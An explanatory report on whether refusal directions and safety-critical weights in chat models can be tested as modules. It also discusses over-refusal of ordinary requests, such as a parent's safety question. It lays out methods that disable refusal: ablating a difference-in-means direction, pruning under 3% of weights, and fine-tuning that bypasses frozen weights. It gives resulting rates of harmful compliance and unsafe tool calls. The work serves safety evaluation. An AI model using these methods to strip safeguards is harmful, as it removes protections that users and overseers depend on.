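# Refusal directions and safety-critical weights as module boundaries for testing language models

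## What does a module boundary give a tester?

Refusal directions and safety-critical weights are parts of a chat model that nobody designed. Researchers pick them out after training because the model's refusals depend on them. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, usually because the request looks harmful. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's internal activity could switch refusal on and off. Pruning experiments, which delete weights and measure the damage, suggest that a small share of weights matters far more to refusal than to general ability.

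Engineers test ordinary software by dividing a program into modules, testing each one alone, and then testing the interfaces between them. A de facto module is a part of a trained network that a tester treats the same way, although it came from training rather than design. Whether refusal directions and safety-critical weights should be treated as modules depends on what a module boundary does for a tester, which is easiest to see in a small program.

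### A payment check and a fraud check

Suppose an online shop runs a payment check that accepts or declines card payments. It first sends the account, the amount and the country to a fraud check, which returns a risk score from 0 to 100. The payment check declines any payment that scores above 80.

Each check is a module, a part with its own job. ISTQB, the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, prefers the word "component" and defines it as a part of a system that testers can test in isolation. The interface is the defined place where one module passes information to the other. Three facts go in and one number comes out, and a tester can read or replace that number.

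A unit test exercises one module alone. To test the fraud check, a tester can give it a payment from a country where the customer has never shopped and see whether the score rises. The payment check is harder to isolate because it calls the fraud check. The tester therefore replaces the fraud check with a stub, which imbus' *The software testing technical terms* defines as a skeletal implementation that replaces a called component. The stub returns whatever score the test needs, such as 10 or 95. An integration test runs the two real modules together and, according to ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), focuses on the interfaces and interactions between them.

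The shop's sales team now requires every payment from a regular customer to go through, while its security team requires every payment from a country new to the account to be blocked.

| Customer | Country | Sales requirement | Security requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Familiar | Accept | None |
| Regular | New | Accept | Decline |
| Occasional | Familiar | None | None |
| Occasional | New | None | Decline |

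The requirements contradict each other in the second row, which covers a regular customer on holiday. Testers call this layout a decision table, and ISTQB recommends it for finding gaps and contradictions in requirements. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so nobody tests every rule for a large system.

Unit tests can easily miss the holiday customer. The fraud team's test passes because the module correctly returns 95 for a new country. The payment team's test also passes, because whoever wrote the stub assumed that regular customers score low and had it return 10. Until the real modules run together, the payment module never receives a 95 for a customer the sales team wants to keep.

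The interface also helps a tester find which module failed. Suppose a stolen card gets through. The fraud check and the payment check could each be at fault, and the result looks the same from outside, but a tester can tell them apart by reading the score passed between them. If the score was 10, the fraud check missed the theft. If it was 95, the fraud check worked and the payment check failed to act on the score.

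Telephone engineers met this problem at scale. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, lists cases in which features that work alone go wrong together. In one, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings anyway, because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. In another, Call Blocking stops an unwelcome caller, but the unanswered call triggers Voice Mail and the caller leaves an unwelcome message. Zave also stresses that some interactions are desirable, such as when a priority rule deliberately lets one feature override another. So a test can expose the conflict over the holiday customer, but somebody at the shop still has to decide which requirement should take priority.

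Coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of branches they take. The payment check has a single decision, so two tests with stubbed scores of 10 and 95 bring both measures to 100%. Coverage would still be 100% if the programmers had forgotten to write any rule for regular customers, because it counts only code that exists. ISTQB warns of such "defects of omission", and of faults that only particular data trigger, such as division by zero.

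### Where boundaries come from

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how an engineer should choose module boundaries. The paper's example is a small indexing program that stores lines of text, generates every rotation of the words in each line, and sorts the results alphabetically. Parnas divided it in two ways. The first division made each processing step a module, from input through rotation and sorting to output. The second gave each module a design decision to hide from the others, such as how lines are stored in memory. Changing that storage format requires changing every module in the first division but only one in the second. On this view, a good interface reveals as little as possible about how its module works.

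Parnas then observed that the two programs could be identical once assembled. The divisions exist in the work assignments and in the documents people use to understand and change the program, and the running code need not show them. A trained language model is like running code with no such documents for its internal parts. If boundaries existed only in designs, looking for them in a network would be pointless.

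*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the interactions among subsystems are weak but not negligible. Its example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature within each room evens out after several hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In the short run each room behaves almost independently. In the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

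Simon put this in a matrix whose entry $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number $\varepsilon$. An observer with no floor plan could find the rooms from the entries. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a better boundary, so modularity is a matter of degree and researchers can measure it.

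Simon noted that complex systems without this structure may largely escape human understanding. He left open whether the world is really built this way or only appears so because people fail to notice the rest. The same doubt applies to any module found in a network with a tool for finding modules. Even a real module, separated from the rest of the network like one of Simon's rooms, would lack the specification Parnas asked for. A tester could measure how separate it is, but would have no description of what should pass across its boundary.

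### What a language model has instead

A language model is one long calculation containing adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights. Training is end to end, meaning that it adjusts the weights together according to the quality of the final output. Nobody assigns a job to any particular group of weights.

Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token is an activation. Leaving out some details, Arditi and colleagues write the work of layer $l$ on token $i$ as

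$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention component (Attn) brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token.

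The running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself. It serves as an interface in one respect, since a tester with access to the model can read or replace the activation at any layer. But it is a very poor interface in Parnas's sense because it hides almost nothing. Any later layer can read what any earlier layer wrote, and Elhage and colleagues calculate "virtual weights" that link even distant layers directly. The stream is also crowded. They estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

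Nor do the individual numbers in the stream have a fixed meaning. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are weighted mixtures of the numbers. If $\hat{r}$ is a direction of length one and $x$ an activation, then

$$s = \hat{r}\cdot x = \sum_j \hat{r}_j x_j$$

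is how far the activation lies along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares such directions to sliders that the model adjusts for each input. For a tester the attraction is obvious: $s$ is a single number, like the risk score.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode features as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is safe but hard to refute, so each feature needs its own evidence. That evidence can depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes, which are simple classifiers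 that read a feature off the activations, were right only 62–75% of the time when they looked for black and white pieces. Probes that looked for "my piece" and "your piece" in the same sort of network reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a feature is a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

The sample also matters because models store many features in overlapping directions (superposition). *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a finite set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that occur alongside the intended one. If the harmful requests in a sample are also blunter than the harmless ones, the "refusal" direction may partly reflect bluntness.

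### Two objectives in one set of weights

The modern chat assistant has something like the shop's two requirements, which are helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate data for each in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The researchers used these choices to train preference models, which score replies, and then trained the assistant to earn high scores.

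The two aims conflicted. A preference model trained mainly on data for one aim did much worse than chance on data for the other, so at least in these data, the reply that was better for one aim tended to be worse for the other. Training on a mixture largely fixed this, and larger preference models were less sensitive to the proportions in the mix. The resulting assistants helped with ordinary requests and politely refused harmful ones.

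An objective conflict is a case where the two aims call for different responses. A model can get such a case wrong by over-refusing, which means refusing a request it should have answered. For example, a parent who wants to keep a child safe might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, in words similar to those of someone with worse intentions. Bai and colleagues noted that stressing harm avoidance too much leads to "safe" replies that do not address what the person needs.

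Helpfulness and harmlessness had separate datasets in the training pipeline. The mixed preference model combined them into one score, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights to increase that score. Nothing in the procedure required the network to keep the two separate, or to form an interface where one passes a result to the other.

The conflicts remain. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve frontier models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. It found contradictory principles in the specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent where the models disagreed most. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reviews that work and adds that mistaken refusals were systematic even among models trained against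 the same specification. It also says that when principles contradict each other, which one prevails depends on annotators and training algorithms.

These tests cover whole systems, though, so they show the reply but not the value passed between modules. When a model refuses to answer the parent, it may have represented the question as harmful, or it may have represented it as harmless and refused anyway. Those faults need different repairs, and a usable boundary inside the model would let a tester tell them apart, as the risk score does for the shop.

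### Five checks for a de facto module

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for validating candidate mechanistic indicators before treating them as safety metrics. How to validate them is less settled. The following five checks were compiled for this report from the testing practice and the facts about networks above; they are not an established standard.

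To test location, researchers check whether they can find the part, and whether they find the same part again with a different sample of requests. The Othello result suggests this is harder than it sounds.

Control means that changing the part changes the behaviour. Finding a part with a probe does not establish control, because a probe can read information that the model never uses. Researchers test control by ablation, which removes a direction, neuron or weight from the computation, and by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Passing this check is necessary but proves little, because disrupting something more general can also change the behaviour, just as cutting a shop's electricity stops it from declining payments.

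A part meets the separation criterion if the rest of the system keeps working when that part is changed. The electricity supply does not meet it. In a language model, testers can check separation by measuring utility, which is performance on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety, before and after the change. The difference in utility is the counterpart of Simon's $\varepsilon$, and separation is a matter of degree.

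A boundary is complete if the whole behaviour passes through the part. Suppose the shop's checkout page also checks an old list of blocked cards without calling the fraud check. A stub that always returns 0 would still prevent most declined payments and leave everything else intact. A tester who checked only control and separation would approve the boundary, and every later test there would miss the list. One way to look for such bypasses in a network is an interchange test, which copies part of the activation from one input's run into another's and measures how much of the behaviour moves with it. If only half of the behaviour moves, the other half depends on something outside the copied part.

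Stability means that the part survives further training. When programmers change a module, they run regression tests to check that nothing broke, and the source code still shows where the module begins and ends. Further training of a language model can shift any of the weights being trained, and no source code marks where the refusal direction was. A tester who measured a boundary in one version of a model therefore has to find it again in the next version before reusing any tests.

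## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

Under the conditions that Arditi and colleagues tested, a single direction largely controls refusal in the open chat models of 2023 and 2024. They studied 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a direction that they could remove to end most refusals of harmful requests, or add to make the model refuse harmless ones. In some of those models, however, instructions placed before the request could undo much of the effect. Results from newer models are mixed.

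### Calculating the direction

Arditi and colleagues calculated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then chose among them using another 32 of each. For every request, they recorded the activations at the tokens between the user's text and the reply. These tokens are part of the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks whose turn it is. Because they are identical for every request, any difference in their activations must come from how the model processed the request.

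For each layer $l$ and template position $i$, they averaged the activations $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ over the requests $t$ in each set, then subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

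The vector $r_i^{(l)}$ is the difference in means. Taking this difference cancels out anything the two sets share, such as being written in English, but keeps everything on which they differ on average, whether or not it is related to refusal.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) explains why this can be the wrong direction. If requests differ more in length than in harmfulness, the direction of greatest variation will reflect length. In the paper's illustrative example, the principal component was nearly perpendicular to the direction along which the behaviour varied.

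Arditi and colleagues also filtered their examples, dropping harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. This gives a cleaner contrast, but in the remaining examples the model refused every harmful request and no harmless ones. We therefore cannot tell from the calculation whether the vector represents harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. The researchers use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and acknowledge that it might represent something like harm or danger.

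Each combination of layer and template position gives one candidate vector, so a model with 32 layers and five template positions has 160. The researchers tested each candidate on the 32 held-back requests of each kind. They chose the vector whose removal reduced refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only make particular opening words, such as "I cannot", more likely.

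### Removing it and adding it

Let $\hat{r}$ be the chosen vector scaled to length one. Directional ablation subtracts from an activation whatever part of it lies along $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x).$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, $x = (4, 2)$, and the direction were $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$ is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4$. Subtracting $4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2)$ from $x$ leaves $(1.6, -1.2)$. The component along $\hat{r}$ is now $0.6 \times 1.6 - 0.8 \times 1.2 = 0$, so later layers get no information from this direction. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, which stops later layers from restoring the component.

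Steering adds the unscaled vector instead, at the layer where the researchers found it:

$$x' = x + r.$$

If $r$ were $(3, 4)$, which has length 5 and points the same way as $\hat{r}$, adding it would change the activation to $(7, 6)$ and raise its component along $\hat{r}$ from 4 to 9. The remainder would still be $(1.6, -1.2)$.

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so a request that started with a higher component still has a higher one afterwards. Ablation sets the component to zero whatever it was before, so it is not the opposite of steering, and zero may not be a normal value. If harmless requests averaged 10 and harmful ones 15, ablation would give both a value that never occurs in ordinary use. In the online shop, this would be like a stub that returned a risk score of 0 when even the safest payments score 10. The payment check might handle the unfamiliar score properly,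 or it might behave unexpectedly.

### Results in the original models

The main test used 100 harmful instructions that had not been used to find the direction. The models refused nearly all of them, but mostly stopped refusing when the direction was removed. The models normally answered another 100 instructions, which were harmless, but adding the vector made them refuse.

Searching for phrases like "I'm sorry" is not enough to score such replies reliably. The search misses refusals in unusual words, and a reply without those phrases may be harmless nonsense. Arditi and colleagues therefore combined a phrase search with a separate classifier that judged whether the reply was unsafe.

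*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) repeated both interventions on two other models and gives the refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after removal | Harmless requests refused, before and after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% → 4% | 3% → 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% → 0% | 2% → 75% |

Removal worked almost completely. Addition was weaker, leaving between a quarter and a third of the harmless requests unrefused.

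Arditi and colleagues also compared the altered models with the originals on standard tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. Apart from some results for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, scores on these tests stayed within the margin of error. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The researchers pointed out that this benchmark includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

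They described the work as proof that such a direction exists, not as a study of the best way to find it. They said that their method relied on rules of thumb, that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that every measure they used to check whether the models stayed coherent was flawed in some way.

### Necessary and sufficient for what?

Removing the direction (ablation) tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it (steering) tests whether it is sufficient. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, ablation can suggest necessity only on a particular distribution of inputs, and steering can suggest sufficiency only in a particular context.

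*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example of the same point. If a researcher changes an activation and refusal changes, that shows the intervention works under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

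The shop example shows why sufficiency is the weaker of the two findings. If a tester overwrites the risk score with 95 and the payment check declines the payment, the tester learns that the payment check responds to high scores, but not whether the fraud check ever produces a 95. Steering can bypass the model's normal computation in the same way. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, also warns that steering puts a model into states outside its normal range.

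Ablation can also understate how much a model relies on a piece of information. The same study notes that a model may hold the same information at several tokens, so if a researcher removes it at one, the model can recover it from another. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by removing the direction at every token. But refusal might also depend on other directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found 11 distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

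The selection rule also limits the conclusion. The researchers rejected any vector whose removal noticeably changed predictions on harmless requests, so it is unsurprising that the chosen one had few side effects. The later benchmark scores are still informative because they were not used in the selection. They show that at least one vector in each model can switch refusal on or off with little effect on general performance, but not that the difference between harmful and harmless requests is usually this easy to separate from everything else.

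### The effect of a system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's request. Arditi and colleagues ran one of their evaluations with and without each model's default system prompt. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of harmful requests without the system prompt and 22.6% with it. The system prompt hardly changed the rate for Qwen 7B.

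Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. This difference in wording could explain part of the gap, and the two families may also differ in how closely they follow system prompts in general. In either case, the researchers had removed the direction at every layer and token, so Llama-2's system prompt must have influenced the reply through some other part of the activations.

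*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says "yes". Across the models it tested, system prompts changed how readily a model refused more than they changed its ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. In the shop, this would be like lowering the payment check's threshold from 80 to 60 without changing the fraud check. More payments would fail, but a tester who watched only the risk score would see no change.

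Assistants are usually deployed with a system prompt. If a tester measures the refusal direction without one, the result may not apply to the deployed assistant.

### Newer models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so there are more points at which a refusal can arise. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) repeated the removal experiment on four open reasoning models. Harmful compliance rose in all four, though less reliably than in the earlier chat models. The side effects were also larger, with scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically falling by 5–30% of their original value. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) later tested one of the four, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on a more varied set of requests. Removing a direction calculated at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent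 answers. The two tests used different requests and scoring, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but if a single direction reliably controlled refusal, the results should not depend so much on the details of the test.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest retest, on five models from different families. The last column of the table shows how much removing the direction changed each model's next-token predictions on ordinary requests, measured as a KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Arditi and colleagues had accepted only vectors that scored below 0.1.

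| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after removal | Harmless requests refused, before and after addition | Shift on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R-7B | 68% → 33% | 0% → 41% (half the replies incoherent) | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% → 59% | 1% → 24% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 0% → 33% | 1.59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% → 100% | 0% → 1% | 11.34 |

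In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, removing the "refusal direction" made the models refuse more. Removing the raw direction left Gemma 3 incoherent, so its result comes from removing an adjusted version. Across the five models, refusal fell more when removing the direction disturbed ordinary predictions less. Only Command-R's direction met the original limit on this disturbance, and Command-R showed the largest drop in refusal.

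A difference in method probably explains part of this. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the harmful and harmless averages were furthest apart, without checking which layer had the most control over refusal. In every model that layer was 81–84% of the way through the network, in the final fifth that Arditi and colleagues had ruled out. The retest therefore does not overturn the original result, but it does show that a direction can separate harmful from harmless requests very well and still control refusal poorly. The choice of layer does not explain everything, because for Mistral and Gemma 3, none of the layers that Gupta and colleagues considered met the original limit on side effects.

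The control experiments give mixed evidence. Removing a random direction barely affected refusal in any of the five models, so the effect depends on which direction is removed. But in one run with Llama, removing the refusal direction lowered refusal from 69% to 62%, while removing the direction of the model's average activation lowered it to 34%. The average activation has no special connection with refusal, so removing it probably lowers refusal by disrupting the model generally.

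The method worked as expected on smaller models from two of the same families. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked its own directions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that removing them lowered refusal and adding them raised it. The method can therefore still work on models from newer families.

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models tools, such as functions for making a bank transfer or changing a student's grade. Depending on the model, 10–52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The component along the refusal direction was lower with tools present in four of the five models. When the researchers restored it to its chat value, 13–34% of the unsafe calls disappeared in four models and 90% in Gemma 3. Most disappeared because the model stopped calling tools, and only a few because it made a safer call, so in this setting the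 direction mainly influenced whether the model acted at all.

The direction therefore passes the check for control in the original 13 models and several later ones, for the kinds of request researchers tried. A tester cannot assume the same result for another model, or for the same model with a different system prompt or a set of tools, without measuring again.

### Is it always the same direction?

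The check for location requires different examples to lead to the same direction. Gupta and colleagues calculated a second direction in each model by comparing harmful requests that it had refused with harmful requests that it had answered. The angle between this direction and the usual one, which comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, ranged from about 31 to 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles, so the two calculations found directions that are related but not the same.

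The original experiment also doesn't show where in the network the direction matters, because Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer at once. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a more precise test on models that take spoken input, removing the direction at one layer at a time and measuring the effect of each removal.

Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in its base model, the version that has not yet been trained as a chat assistant. This suggests that chat training made use of a distinction already present in the base model. However, a direction calculated in the base model does not reliably control refusal in the chat model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, removing the base model's direction from the Qwen chat model cut refusal of harmful requests from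 85% to 13%, but in Gemma refusal fell only from 98% to 87%. Adding the base directions made Qwen refuse only 27% of harmless requests and Gemma only 9%.

The refusal direction only partly meets the location criterion. Researchers can usually find a direction related to refusal, but which one they find depends on the examples they use, the layer they examine and the rule they use to choose among candidates.

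## Which weights does refusal depend on, and are they a separate part?

A refusal direction exists only in a model's activations, which are computed anew for each request. The weights stay the same between requests, so they are more like a module's code. Researchers eliminated nearly all refusals in the 2023 Llama-2 chat models by deleting under 3% of the weights, and the models kept much of their general ability. But those weights look separate largely because the researchers had first excluded the weights that ordinary tasks need most. Further training can also undo refusal even when the weights that matter most to it are frozen. Refusal therefore has some weights of its own, but they are only part of what it depends on.

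### Scoring weights on two kinds of data

Engineers have long pruned networks to make them smaller, scoring each weight's importance and deleting the lowest-scoring weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used such scores to look for weights that matter to safety and little else. They scored each weight in the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with ordinary answers. The paper calls single weights "neurons", a word that usually means a unit with many weights.

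One of the scores, SNIP, starts from the loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$, which is low when the model considers the reply in example $x$ likely. The score of the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix $W$ is

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 2 with a derivative of 0.01 scores only 0.02, although it is four times as large. Taking the absolute value keeps increases in loss on some examples from cancelling out decreases on others. The estimate covers one weight at a time, so it cannot predict the effect of removing millions of weights together, and the researchers had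 to delete them to measure it.

Another score, Wanda, needs no derivatives. It multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of the numbers that reach it:

$$I(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ across the replies in the dataset. A large weight scores low if its input is nearly always close to zero. SNIP estimates the effect on the final loss, whereas Wanda estimates the effect on the output of the weight's own layer.

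Wei and colleagues also developed ActSVD, which scores components of a whole matrix. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one components, each of which contributes to the layer's output along a single direction. ActSVD collects a layer's outputs $WX$ on a dataset and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of their magnitude. If the columns of $U$ are the top $r$ directions, then $UU^{\top}W$ is the matrix with $r$ components that best reproduces the layer's outputs on that dataset. A component matters to safety if removing it would greatly change the layer's outputs on refusals.

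The last step is subtraction. Suppose a layer has ten weights. The four with the highest safety scores are {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the four with the highest utility scores are {3, 4, 5, 6}. The safety-critical weights are those in the safety set but not in the utility set:

$$\{1,2,3,4\} \setminus \{3,4,5,6\} = \{1,2\}.$$

The Jaccard index measures how much the two sets overlap by dividing the number of weights they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Here it is 2/6, or about 0.33. For components, the method subtracts geometrically, keeping only the part of the safety direction at right angles to the utility direction. If the safety direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the utility direction is $(1, 0)$, that part is $(0, 0.8)$.

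In this example, weights 3 and 4 may matter to refusal as much as weights 1 and 2. They are excluded only because other tasks need them too. Wei and colleagues explain why a model should have many such weights. To refuse a request for steps to commit fraud, it must identify that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply, and much of that is ordinary language ability.

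The online shop could work the same way. Its fraud check and its delivery department might both use the customer address book. Deleting only the code unique to the fraud check would stop the fraud check and leave deliveries running, but that code would not be the whole fraud check.

### What deletion did to Llama-2

Wei and colleagues measured refusal on 100 harmful requests. They measured utility as average accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks, which cover reading, common sense and school science. The table gives results for the 7-billion-weight model.

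| What the researchers deleted | Harmful requests not refused | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.58 |
| Top safety weights, without subtraction | All | About 0.35 |
| Safety weights left after subtraction (under 3% of weights) | Nearly all | Above 0.5 |
| Safety components left after subtraction (under 2.5% of components) | 71% | 0.58 |

Without subtraction, deleting the top safety weights leaves the model with an accuracy of 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the six tasks offer two options and the other three usually offer four. The top safety weights therefore fail the separation check. The researchers also scored refusals only by searching for phrases, so nonsense would count as a failure to refuse.

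Subtraction gives a much cleaner result, but a fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Deleting components kept accuracy at 0.58 but left 29% of the refusals. The six multiple-choice tasks also measure only a narrow part of what a chat model can do, since they don't test long answers or moral judgment.

The scores are informative. Deleting 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 0.5 and made the model noticeably less safe. Deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores instead left accuracy largely stable and made the model slightly better at resisting some attempts to get around its refusals. In the 13-billion-weight model, however, deleting the weights with the lowest Wanda scores weakened that resistance.

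The top safety and utility weights overlapped less in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, and so did the safety and utility components. A tester looking for weights that serve only refusal would therefore have a better chance of finding them in the MLP layers.

Wei and colleagues compared their method with probing. They trained a linear probe on each of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer, and more than half of the probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But at any given level of accuracy on the six tasks, deleting the heads with the best probes removed less refusal than the subtraction method did. Information about harm seems to be available almost everywhere in the model, whether or not refusal uses it there. A tester who chose a boundary by probe accuracy would have more than 500 candidates and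 little reason to prefer one over another.

### Exclusive weights in smaller networks

Some functions other than refusal also have weights that serve only them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for such weights in much smaller networks by training masks. A mask is a set of on-off switches, one for each weight. The researchers kept a trained network's weights fixed and trained only the switches on a chosen task, with a penalty for each weight left on. After training, only the weights that the task needed were still on. Inverting the mask deletes exactly those weights and shows what the rest of the network can do alone.

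In image classifiers, applying a mask trained on every class except one sharply reduced accuracy on the missing class but only slightly reduced it on the others. Each class therefore had some weights of its own, even though such classifiers are thought to rely heavily on shared features. Without the weights exclusive to aeroplanes, a network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. It could still use the background but had lost the features that distinguish aeroplanes. The safety-critical weights in Llama-2 may similarly turn a general understanding of a request into a refusal, while the understanding itself depends on shared weights.

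Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that one set of weights accounts for all refusals. They trained networks to take four numbers and return two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$. The networks learned addition twice, in largely separate weights, instead of reusing one addition routine. With only the weights selected for the first sum, one recurrent network got that sum right 100% of the time and the second sum 1% of the time. With only the remaining weights, it got the first sum right 2% of the time and the second 100% of the time. How far two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same calculation.

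If a chat model behaves similarly, it could use different weights to refuse requests about weapons and requests about fraud, even though the decision is the same. Researchers would then learn nothing about one set by deleting the other unless their test requests covered both topics. The experiments used toy arithmetic, so this is only a possibility for refusal.

### Freezing the weights that matter most

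If refusal depended only on a fixed set of weights, freezing those weights should preserve it during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when every example is harmless. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama-2 model on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the proportion of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

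| Share of all weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Freezing the weights helped after fine-tuning on 10 examples but hardly at all after 100, even though 67% of the model was frozen. A set that large must have included many weights that refusal shares with other tasks. More than two billion weights could still change, however, and Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original mechanism.

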